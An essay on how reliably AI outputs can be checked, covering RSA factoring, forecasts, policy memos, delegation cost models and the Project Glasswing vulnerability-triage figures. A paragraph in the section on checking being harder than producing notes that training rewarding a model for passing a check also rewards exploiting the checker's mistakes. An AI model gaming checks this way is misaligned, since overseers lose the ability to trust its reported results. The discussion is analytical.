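# How well AI work on security, forecasting, governance and strategy can be checked

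## What makes an AI output easy or hard to check

Checkability is how reliably, quickly and cheaply someone who did not produce an output can tell whether it is correct. It matters more than it used to because AI systems now do much of the work that people once commissioned from specialists, such as finding and repairing software flaws, writing mathematical proofs, forecasting events, drafting rules and giving strategic advice. These outputs range from ones that anyone can check in a second to ones that nobody knows how to check.

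Cryptography offers an extreme example of an output that is easy to check. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security began publishing such products as a challenge, and it later added RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored it on 19 September 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. His announcement, *RSA-896* (2026), contains little more than the number and its two 135-digit factors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, which works out at roughly 1,100 graphics processors running at once. Confirming the answer takes one multiplication, which a laptop can do in well under a second. A reader can check the last three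 digits by hand, because the factors end in 919 and 489, whose product ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

The check does not depend on trusting whoever did the work. Earlier that month, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, had posted a 130-digit divisor of another challenge number, RSA-260, with almost no explanation of how it was found. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that readers only had to divide RSA-260 by that number to check the result.

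Suppose an AI system writes a memo advising a government to license the training of large AI models. No test of the text alone can show whether the advice is right. If the government follows it and things go well, they might have gone well anyway. If the government declines, nobody sees what licensing would have done. Ministers may also disagree about how much growth to give up for how much safety, and therefore about what would make the advice right.

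Much of the work that people hope AI will do for safety looks more like the memo. Discussion of such work often starts with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argued for a wider programme. It said that humanity has to see the dangers of rapid AI progress coming, coordinate on a response and carry it out. AI could help at each stage, with forecasts, with negotiating and verifying treaties, and with information security that keeps powerful models from spreading. The argument depends largely on timing, because when capabilities change from month to month, developing a protective tool even slightly sooner could mean having it before the danger arrives. Cheap AI labour also makes some new methods practical, such as exploring a very large range of possible agreements and how each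 coalition would view them. Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should already be making such tools a focus. If they succeed, people will have a great deal of AI advice to check.

### Five questions about any check

The same five questions apply to a factorisation and to a policy memo.

1. What decides correctness? For RSA-896 it is arithmetic. For a forecast it is the event, and for a program it may be a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do.
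2. How long does the answer take? A multiplication is instant, while a forecast about 2040 has to wait for 2040.
3. What does the check cost, in money, computing and expert time?
4. How many errors does it catch? The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a given check catches. Multiplying the factors in full catches every wrong pair. Comparing only the last three digits would let through about one in 400 random pairs of large primes.
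5. What does a pass leave unproved? The multiplication does not establish that both factors are prime (a separate quick test does), or how much of the work Claude did. Nor does it bear on the longer keys in everyday use: Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged 2048-bit RSA still out of reach for conventional computers.

The detection rate needs some care, because it does not by itself tell anyone how far to trust a pass. Suppose a share *w* of the outputs is wrong, and the check catches a share *d* of the wrong ones and lets every correct one through. The share of wrong answers among the outputs that pass is then

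*w*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *wd*).

If one output in five is wrong and the check catches 90% of errors, about 2.4% of the outputs that pass are still wrong. With the same check, that share rises to about 13% if three in five outputs are wrong. So to judge how likely a checked output is to be right, a buyer needs to know how often the producer's outputs are wrong before checking, as well as how good the check is.

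### Verifier's law

Checkability also affects what AI systems learn to do well. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), starts by observing that checking an answer can be easier or harder than producing it. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

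According to Wei's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Wei lists five properties that make this work: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks solutions by how good they are. Fitting 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon is a problem with all five. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that in effect guesses and checks at very large scale, handles problems of this type.

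A training run needs those properties, but a client can manage with less. A ministry with one draft law to check can wait a month for a verdict and does not need a thousand verdicts at once. Some work is therefore poorly suited to training but still checkable enough to buy.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of test cases for a programming problem, which are tedious to prepare but make every later check quick. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists similarly easy checks, including automated tests for code, proof assistants such as Lean (software that checks each step of a proof) and clicking on a web address that a model supplies. The last example illustrates the fifth question, because a click shows that the page exists, but someone still has to read it to learn whether it supports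 the claim.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) similarly says that measurements of how long a task AI can complete undersample "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to evaluate. A small experiment in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) partly fills this gap. It gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years and found steady partial progress, which a verdict of useful or useless would have hidden. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker would have had nothing to grade. One task is thin evidence, but it counts against reading Wei's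 law as a claim that AI doesn't improve wherever checks are missing. AI may be getting better at writing unverifiable memos without readers being able to tell.

### When checking is harder than producing

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists spend much of their time on a class of problems called NP, which are, roughly, those whose solutions are easy to check, so their experience is weak evidence that checking is easy in general. People who are hopeful about delegating work to AI often rely on this intuition.

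Outside that class, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. RSA-896 is another example. Whoever made this 270-digit number only had to multiply two primes. Anyone who has the factors can easily check that it has exactly two and that both are prime, but without them, no known method can confirm this with much less computation than factoring the number.

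This suggests a reply to Wentworth: reviewers could require the producer to supply whatever makes an output easy to check, and reject outputs that lack it. If a program is too tangled for anyone to tell whether it stops, they could ask for a simpler one. Similarly, it is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but fairly easy to confirm a correct report of a particular flaw, so one AI system could search another's work for flaws and people would only have to check the ones it reports.

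An AI output is much easier to check when a single example can settle the matter than when it claims that something is absent. Confirming and repairing a hundred flaws does not show that none remain, and a critic's failure to find another may only show the critic's limits. Much of what a client wants to hear from a strategic adviser is a claim of absence, such as that the plan has no fatal weakness or that the adviser has overlooked no better option.

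Checking is less reliable when someone is looking for outputs that fool the checker. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes is a poor guide to how often the check will catch flaws that a producer has placed where it is weakest. In the example above, if the rate fell from 90% to 50% with one output in five still wrong, the share of wrong answers among the passes would rise from 2.4% to 11%. This can happen without malice, because training that rewards a model for passing a check also rewards it for exploiting the check's mistakes. Wei's mechanism can therefore produce the problem that worries Wentworth.

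*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) applies the argument to everyday life and uses it to explain Wentworth's disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects more from delegation. (Other people familiar with Christiano's views dispute that account of them.) Someone buying a refrigerator, for example, cannot verify that a given model is the best one by their own long-term values. A purported proof would not help, since the buyer does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. Buyers do not seem to need the best refrigerator, since one with a few unnoticed defects is still much better than anything they could build at home. That is less reassuring for advice on AI policy, where an unnoticed defect may do great harm and the government may not get to try different advice afterward.

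### Kinds of difficulty

An AI output can be hard to check for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Some checks are merely expensive. Fact-checking every statement in a long report can take longer than writing it, but the procedure is known and more money pays for more checking. Other checks are slow. Spending more won't make a forecast resolve sooner, but a memo that nobody can judge today may be much easier to judge in six months, once some of its predictions have resolved.

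Delay and expense are not the only things that make an output hard to check. Sometimes there is no agreed criterion, as when two ministries want different things from the same regulation. More time and money will not help until they settle what they want. Sometimes there is a criterion, but only human judges can apply it, and they make predictable mistakes, such as mistaking confidence for accuracy. A larger panel may repeat the same error. *Benchmarking Real Work* draws part of this distinction by separating tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to establish.

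Checking an output can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. An AI trader can practise with virtual money and then real money, with tolerable losses. Alignment researchers cannot deploy a misaligned superintelligence and learn from the catastrophe. Some security and defence advice is similar, since a plan for surviving a crisis can only be tested directly in a real crisis.

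### Seven outputs compared

The table lists seven kinds of output from easiest to hardest to check. The "trusted base" of a formal proof is the software and assumptions that the proof relies on but does not cover. The entries are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Output | What decides correctness | Time to an answer | Cost of the check | Errors the check catches | What a pass leaves unproved |
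|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal proof | A program checks each step against the rules of logic | Seconds to hours | Low, once the proof is in formal language | Nearly all invalid steps | That the theorem says what the client meant; that the trusted base is sound |
| 2. Vulnerability report | Whether the reported attack works on the software | Minutes to days | Low to moderate | Most false reports, if a working attack comes with them | How much the flaw matters in practice; that there are no others |
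| 3. Patch | Whether the attack now fails and the software still works | Minutes to days | Moderate | The failures that the tests cover | Behaviour outside the tests; variants of the attack |
| 4. Short-range forecast | The event | Days to months | Low per question, but one needs many questions | Few from a single forecast; consistent bias over many | Skill on other kinds of question |
| 5. Long-range forecast | The event, if the question still makes sense by then | Years or decades | Little money, much waiting | Very few, since so few forecasts resolve | Whether the forecaster had skill or luck |
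| 6. Draft regulation | Existing law, for consistency; contested goals, for merit | Days for consistency, years for effects | Moderate for legal review, high for studying effects | Many drafting errors, few errors of policy | That the rule achieves its purpose at an acceptable cost |
| 7. Strategic recommendation | Often nothing that all parties accept | Years, or never | High | Factual slips; an unknown share of bad judgment | That the advice beat the alternatives |

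Some of these rankings are debatable. A long-range forecast ranks above a draft regulation because everyone can agree in advance on what would make the forecast right. An official who must act this year might well reverse the two, since a lawyer can find a contradiction in a draft within days, while the forecast can't be tested until long after the decision. The vulnerability report and the patch are also close. The report ranks higher because a single demonstration can show that the attack works, while checking a patch also means confirming that nothing else has broken.

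## Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of doing the work

A client who gives a task to an AI system saves most of the cost of producing the work, but has to pay for a check and accept any errors it misses. This is usually a good trade when checks are cheap and reliable. For strategic advice, clients rarely have the numbers they need to judge whether it is.

### The delegation rule

Suppose a person needs *C* hours to do a task. An AI system does it for the equivalent of *a* hours, and someone then spends *v* hours checking the result. The AI is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the check catches the error with probability *d* (the detection rate). A person then redoes the task, which takes *C* hours. An error that the check misses causes a loss *L*, also measured in hours.

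The client pays *a* + *v* whatever happens. With probability 1 − *p* the AI is wrong, and the client then pays either *C* or *L*, depending on whether the check works. So the expected cost of delegating is

*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)(*dC* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

On the simplest version of the rule, the client should delegate if this comes to less than *C*.

Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary. In both, the task takes a person 10 hours and the AI 0.2 hours, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the person redoes the work if a check catches an error. Checking a software patch takes one hour and catches 90% of errors, and each missed error loses 40 hours. Delegation then takes an expected total of 0.2 + 1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40) = 3.8 hours, well below 10. Checking a strategy memo takes six hours and catches only 30% of errors, and each missed error loses 200 hours. The expected total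 is then 0.2 + 6 + 0.2 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 200) = 34.8 hours, so delegating the memo looks like a bad idea.

Even if the AI never made mistakes, the client would still spend *a* + *v*, which is 1.2 hours for the patch and 6.2 for the memo. This limits how much time delegation can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks in 44 occupations, considered a similar routine, in which an expert reviews the AI's output and does the task by hand if the output is not good enough. When OpenAI announced the study, it said that AI could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the study's own figure for GPT-5 was a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times once it counted review and rework. Review time alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

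### Charging the human for errors too

The comparison so far favors human authors because it assumes their memos are always right. Suppose they also get one memo in five wrong, and that 30% of those errors are caught before anyone acts on them. The expected total for a human memo is then 10 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 200 = 38 hours, so delegation, at 34.8 hours, now takes less time.

This still favors the human, because it includes no separate review of the human memo. If a colleague also spends six hours reviewing that memo, and someone redoes it when the review finds an error, the total is 44.6 hours. If both memos get the same review and have the same error and detection rates, delegation always saves *C* − *a*, however large the loss from a mistake.

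On the other hand, the rule leaves out two costs that count against delegation. Reviewers sometimes reject correct work, and people sometimes make errors when they redo rejected work. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, and let *H* be the full expected cost of human work, including its undetected errors (38 hours for the memo). The cost of delegating becomes

*a* + *v* + *pfH* + (1 − *p*)(*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

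Allowing for errors in redone work raises the time for the delegated memo from 34.8 to 36.5 hours. If the reviewer also rejects one correct memo in 20, the time rises to 38 hours and delegating no longer saves any. With the same two corrections, the delegated patch still takes only 4.4 hours, compared with 10.8 for a human patch.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows what happens to the simple delegation cost when one input changes and the others stay the same.

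| Input | Patch, input halved | Patch, input doubled | Memo, input halved | Memo, input doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (1 − *p*) | 2.5 | 6.4 | 20.5 | 63.4 |
| Loss from a missed error (*L*) | 3.4 | 4.6 | 20.8 | 62.8 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 6.5 | not possible | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| Checking cost (*v*) | 3.3 | 4.8 | 31.8 | 40.8 |
| Human production cost (*C*) | 2.9 | 5.6 | 34.5 | 35.4 |
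| AI production cost (*a*) | 3.7 | 4.0 | 34.7 | 35.0 |

None of these changes makes it cheaper to write the patch by hand. For the memo, the error rate and the loss matter most, followed by the detection rate. The production costs are the easiest inputs to measure but hardly matter.

The loss affects both human and AI memos, so it matters less for the choice between them than the table suggests. If their error rates are equal, doubling *L* adds 28 hours to each memo and leaves the gap at 3.2 hours. A difference in error rates matters more, because *L* magnifies it. The gap disappears if the AI's error rate is about 22% and the human's is 20%, or if reviewers catch only 21% of the AI's errors but 30% of the human's.

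I doubt anyone knows these rates to within two percentage points for strategic advice.

Clients estimate *p* by checking past work, and those checks miss errors. If one memo in five is wrong and the check catches 30% of the wrong ones, the client sees a failure rate of 6% and may conclude that the AI is right 94% of the time. Putting that figure into the rule gives a cost of 14.8 hours rather than 34.8. The client could correct for this if *d* were known, but measuring *d* requires a set of memos whose errors someone has already found. Planting errors in memos can partly replace such a set, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Estimating *L* means working out what the bad advice caused, which is often as hard as judging the advice.

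Expert grading can take less time than doing the work, but experts often disagree. The tasks in GDPval took professionals seven hours on average, and graders spent over an hour on each comparison between finished pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Those tasks were self-contained and came with all the context, so experts could easily agree less often about a government's strategy.

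Lijo's model suggests that when the AI's error rate is uncertain, it is better to overestimate it than to underestimate it. The model assumes that checking has diminishing returns, with a chance of 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*) of finding an existing error within *V* hours, where *κ* is the average time needed to find it. Reviewers who think the AI is ten times more reliable than it is lose up to 6.7*κ* per task, counting the damage from errors they miss, while those who think it is ten times less reliable lose only 1.4*κ*.

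Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked short briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. The reviewer was a single AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so this is weak evidence about people.

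If six hours of checking catches 30% of the memo's errors, *κ* is about 17 hours, and the same model gives the odd result that the best check lasts nearly 14 hours, longer than writing the memo. That check would lower the total only from 34.8 to 32.7 hours. Even that may be optimistic, since some errors of judgment won't show up however long someone rereads the text.

### When small differences in checking ability matter

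People also differ in how well they check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide for themselves how much to delegate and how hard to check. The paper's cost formula is nearly the same as the one above, but it allows for human failure, both at the first attempt and when redoing rejected work. Workers vary in how easily they can do the task by hand and in how many errors they find for a given effort. Their employer has more at stake in the result than they do.

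In this model, a worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all of it. A tiny difference in ability can therefore switch a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure. If doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, the formulas imply that a worker whose checking ability is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 does everything by hand, while a worker at 0.36 delegates everything and checks at about three-quarters of full effort. The second worker succeeds about 74% of the time, so the employer is slightly worse off than with the first.

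Workers who can barely check the AI's work delegate without checking whenever the task would take them more than 1.4 units of effort by hand, and their success rate drops from 75% to 65%. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the threshold falls to 0.7 units. Workers who need between 0.7 and 1.4 units then stop doing the task themselves, and their success rate drops from 75% to 70%. Better AI can therefore make an organisation's results worse, even if everyone knows exactly how good the AI is.

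Employers can probably rely on the broad lesson that people who are good at the job but bad at checking should be the last to delegate. I would put less weight on the sudden jumps, which depend on tasks being equally hard and on heavy delegation having no extra cost. When Huang and colleagues relax those assumptions, the boundaries become less sharp, although some workers still improve and others still get worse. An organisation with many kinds of tasks would probably drift gradually towards unchecked work.

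The paper illustrates the model with radiology data, but these don't test it. One clinician judged 38 X-ray cases for 14 conditions each. Working alone, the clinician got every condition right in 17 cases, compared with 15 with AI help and 14 for the AI alone. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The clinician's recorded time was longer with AI, and the paper finds a time saving only by subtracting an estimate of time spent on the interface. It also drops cases in which clinicians rejected a correct AI answer, an error that the simple delegation rule ignores.

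### Why cheaper production encourages unchecked use

If AI work became free, the delegated memo would still take 34.6 hours, down from 34.8, so it isn't obvious why falling production costs should lead anyone to skip the check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation based on two costs that change differently.

In a model by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the task is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience, so more computing power doesn't reduce it. Firms automate a task once AI can do it for less than a person's wage, but they verify the result only if they can afford to. As AI gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating but remain too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues put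 corporate strategy and macroeconomic policy in this group because whoever approves the work is accountable for it for years.

The time the firm will spend on checking depends on how much of the loss it bears. Under the simple delegation rule, a check is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *C*) is greater than *v*. For the memo, the firm must bear more than 110 hours of the 200-hour loss. Suppose it bears only 20. The firm then expects to spend or lose 12.8 hours with a human memo, 9.6 with a checked AI memo and 4.2 with an unchecked one, so it skips the check. If producing the AI memo still took nine hours, the figure for the unchecked version would be 13 hours and the firm would keep the human author. Faster production has moved the firm from human work to unchecked AI work, while the expected total for the firm and others together has risen from 38 to 40.2 hours.

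In an interview with Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini compares these hidden risks to technical debt, meaning flaws in software that someone will eventually have to pay to fix. Catalini and colleagues propose, as one remedy, making firms liable for more of the damage. In the memo example, liability for just over 55% of the loss would make the check worthwhile. Huang and colleagues say that paying workers for checking can also help if the employer can observe the checking.

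Some of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. It counts unverified AI work as adding nothing to useful production, but the unchecked patch in the first example comes to an expected 8.2 hours, less than the 10.8 for the human one. The model also ties the difficulty of verification to how long the outcome takes to appear. That fits a judgment about whether a policy will work, but not a legal review of the draft, which doesn't require waiting for the policy's effects.

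Catalini and colleagues also argue that automating junior work will leave fewer people with the experience to check work. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is a plausible warning sign, but the figure measures employment rather than the ability to check.

### Ways to lower the cost of checking

The most promising remedy is usually to require evidence along with the output. If the AI supplied the exact passage behind each factual claim in the memo, and this halved the checking time to three hours and raised the detection rate to 50%, the cost of delegation would fall from 34.8 to 24.2 hours. Raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% instead would lower it only to 27.7 hours. Lijo similarly predicts that making work easier to verify reduces both missed errors and total time, while better accuracy mainly saves time because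 people respond to it by checking less.

Evidence does harm when it covers only the parts that were already easy to check. A reviewer may confirm 40 quotations, feel reassured and barely look at the argument connecting them. If the check then takes three hours but catches only 10% of errors, the total for delegation is 39.4 hours, more than without the evidence.

Sampling takes even less checking time, and Catalini and colleagues think it is inevitable once there is more AI output than experts can check. But as a way of catching errors, it saves less time overall than checking everything. Checking a random half of the memos brings the average to 37.5 hours per memo, halfway between checking all of them (34.8) and checking none (40.2). Sampling makes more sense when there are too few experts to check everything, or when the sample provides information about the rest of the work.

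A client needs many samples to justify stopping the checks altogether. As a rule of thumb, Lijo says, it takes about 3/*q* audits without a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. The six-hour memo check stops being worth doing once the AI's error rate falls below about 10.5%. Showing that the rate is this low would take 27 clean audits if audits caught every error, but 94, or more than 560 hours of reviewing, if they caught 30%. Sampling also often misses rare disasters. If ten outputs in 10,000 are disastrous, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

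Automated pre-screening can remove obvious errors before a person sees the work. Its value depends on whether it catches errors that the human reviewer would miss. Suppose a screen takes 0.1 hours and catches 30% of the memo's errors. If the screen and the reviewer catch errors independently, together they catch 51% and the total falls to 26.9 hours. If the screen catches only errors that the reviewer would have found anyway, the total with both is 34.9 hours, and the client would do better to use the screen alone. Screens that raise many alarms can also shift the bottleneck to triage, as with the backlog in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with AI.

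Monperrus, who writes about software engineering, would go further and take people out of routine checking. Monperrus argues that reviewers facing machine-speed output get tired, cut corners and end up approving everything, so the only stable arrangement is for AI both to write and to review. The warning about fatigue is sound, and a human check that catches nothing is worse than no check because it takes time and creates false confidence. But the conclusion doesn't follow for every kind of work. People can design tests, examine disputed cases and audit samples without reading everything. An AI reviewer may also share the AI author's errors, and it can't supply a standard of correctness for strategic advice that lacks one.

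Finally, clients can ask for smaller units of work. If a patch comes in ten pieces and an error affects only one, a person has to redo one hour of work instead of ten, which cuts the expected time from 3.8 to about 2.2 hours. For the memo, redoing work after catching an error accounts for only 0.6 of the 34.8 hours, so splitting it up helps little unless it also makes errors easier to find.

Checking small units separately works badly when the important errors lie in how the pieces fit together. Each section of a strategy memo may be sensible while the plan as a whole spends the same budget twice. High scores on the pieces can also be misleading. If ten pieces are each right 98% of the time, independently of one another, all ten are right only about 82% of the time, even before counting conflicts between them. Someone still has to read the whole memo, and the client should include those hours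 in *v*.

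## Checking a reported vulnerability and its patch

A vulnerability is a fault in software that an attacker can use to do harm. A report of one is fairly easy to check, because the reporter can supply an input that makes the software fail and anyone with a copy can try it. But the maintainers (the people who look after the software) need to know more than this test shows, and they usually work through four steps.

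1. Reproduce the fault. Someone runs the triggering input, often on a copy of the program built with a sanitizer, a tool that prints a report when the program misuses memory.
2. Confirm that an attacker can reach it. A function may crash when a test calls it directly and yet never receive such an input in real use. Projects also exclude some attacks from their responsibility, such as those that require control of the machine already.
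3. Remove duplicates. One mistake in the code can cause many different crashes, and someone else may have reported or fixed it.
4. Rate severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical, so that maintainers know what to fix first.

Trying to reproduce a reported vulnerability takes little effort and eliminates most invented reports, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that a report is false. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, had autonomous systems find and repair flaws in open-source software. One bug crashed its program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran an input only once discarded valid demonstrations. Another bug was an integer overflow, which the most common sanitizer does not detect.

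Judging a report is less reliable without an input that triggers the vulnerability. The competition included 13 alerts from static-analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, and five of the alerts were false. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgment classified 9 and 10 of the 13 correctly.

Removing duplicates can also merge separate errors. Tools that grouped crashes by function treated five memory errors in a competition project as one, because the errors were in the same function and differed only by line number.

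These checks take expert time. In September 2025, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a security team of seven and was getting three or four security reports a week. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several team members. Most reports did not describe a security problem.

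### Why a working demonstration does not settle severity

A triggering input shows only that the program misbehaves, and a crash report contains little of the information needed to judge severity. Severity depends on what attackers could do with the fault where people run the software. This depends on whether a stranger can send the input over a network, whether the faulty feature is on by default, and whether the attacker can only crash the program or can take control of the machine.

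Even faults of the same type can differ greatly in severity. On its public dashboard of flaws found by its models, Anthropic (2026) lists two cases of a program writing past the end of a block of memory. A two-byte overflow in how the cryptography library wolfSSL handles certificate dates is rated low, while an overflow in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP is rated critical.

A demonstration is more informative if it shows more than a crash. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model built a working attack that used another wolfSSL flaw to forge security certificates, which would let an attacker pose as a bank's website. The attack shows that the flaw matters. But a demonstration only sets a lower bound on the harm, since a reporter who shows a crash may have missed a way to turn it into something worse.

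Assessors often disagree about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's models and the maintainers had assessed. The models rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, which is a good reason to prefer their rating, and Anthropic generally defers to them under its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy. But they also have a reason to rate flaws lower, because a high rating creates urgent work for them.

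Waiting to see what attackers do doesn't settle the question either. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could be because most of the flaws were minor or because maintainers fixed them in time.

### Project Glasswing

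Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes a running count of how many of the flaws found in those scans reach each stage from discovery to patch.

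Six outside security firms do most of the triage, and Anthropic handles a few cases itself. The reviewers reproduce a finding and reassess its severity. If the finding is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers.

By 22 May 2026 the model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and had estimated that 6,202 of them were high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Of the rest, 165 were false positives and 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated.

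Far fewer findings had led to a patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to 281 projects as of that day, with 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The patched share had risen from about 6% to 12%, but the number of disclosed vulnerabilities without a known patch had also grown, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

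The patch count is uncertain. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches. On the other hand, VulnCheck found only 217 findings marked as fixed in the detailed ledger that accompanies the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that lower number. VulnCheck's list of 442 published flaws suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

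Outsiders can check even less about the partners' results. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July. Anthropic's totals draw on a survey of some partners, and the public ledger covers only the open-source work.

### What counts as a true positive

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 open-source findings and confirmed 6,009, which gives what Anthropic calls a true positive rate of 94.2%. The term includes bugs that someone had already reported, and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code or because the attack is outside what the project tries to prevent. A finding can therefore count as a true positive after passing only the first of the four steps.

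Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

The 94.2% rate also doesn't apply to everything that maintainers receive. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosed findings without an outside review, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings. The rate may not hold for the roughly 31,600 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, since the programme gives priority to findings that look serious.

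Anthropic says that independent human triage limits how many vulnerabilities it can disclose. The model can scan another project whenever computing power is available, but each finding needs someone who can reproduce it and understand the code around it. If reviewing a candidate took one working day, which is within curl's range, the unreviewed candidates would take about 126 person-years. Adding reviewers would also move part of the queue to the maintainers. In May, Anthropic reported that high or critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

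### What maintainers receive

In the same update, Anthropic described a flood of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports reaching open-source maintainers. But by October, the reports curl received that were made with AI were typically accurate, though much too wordy, according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*. He wrote that the project could not ignore real flaws just because AI had found them. The project's disclosure policy now asks people not to paste in very long AI-generated explanations.

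A correct vulnerability report can take more work than a bogus one, which only has to be rejected. Even a minor flaw needs a patch and usually a public notice. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described all of curl's key maintainers as strained and overloaded. Over the previous few years, they had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity. From 26 October, curl therefore told people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anybody could help assess them.

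That month Anthropic also began offering OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers findings with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). curl signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, with triggering inputs and, in many cases, patches. The scanner itself rated one of them medium and 44 low (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

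Four days later, VulnCheck looked at 34 of the scanner's reports that were already public. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. They had rejected 76% of the 25 they had assessed.

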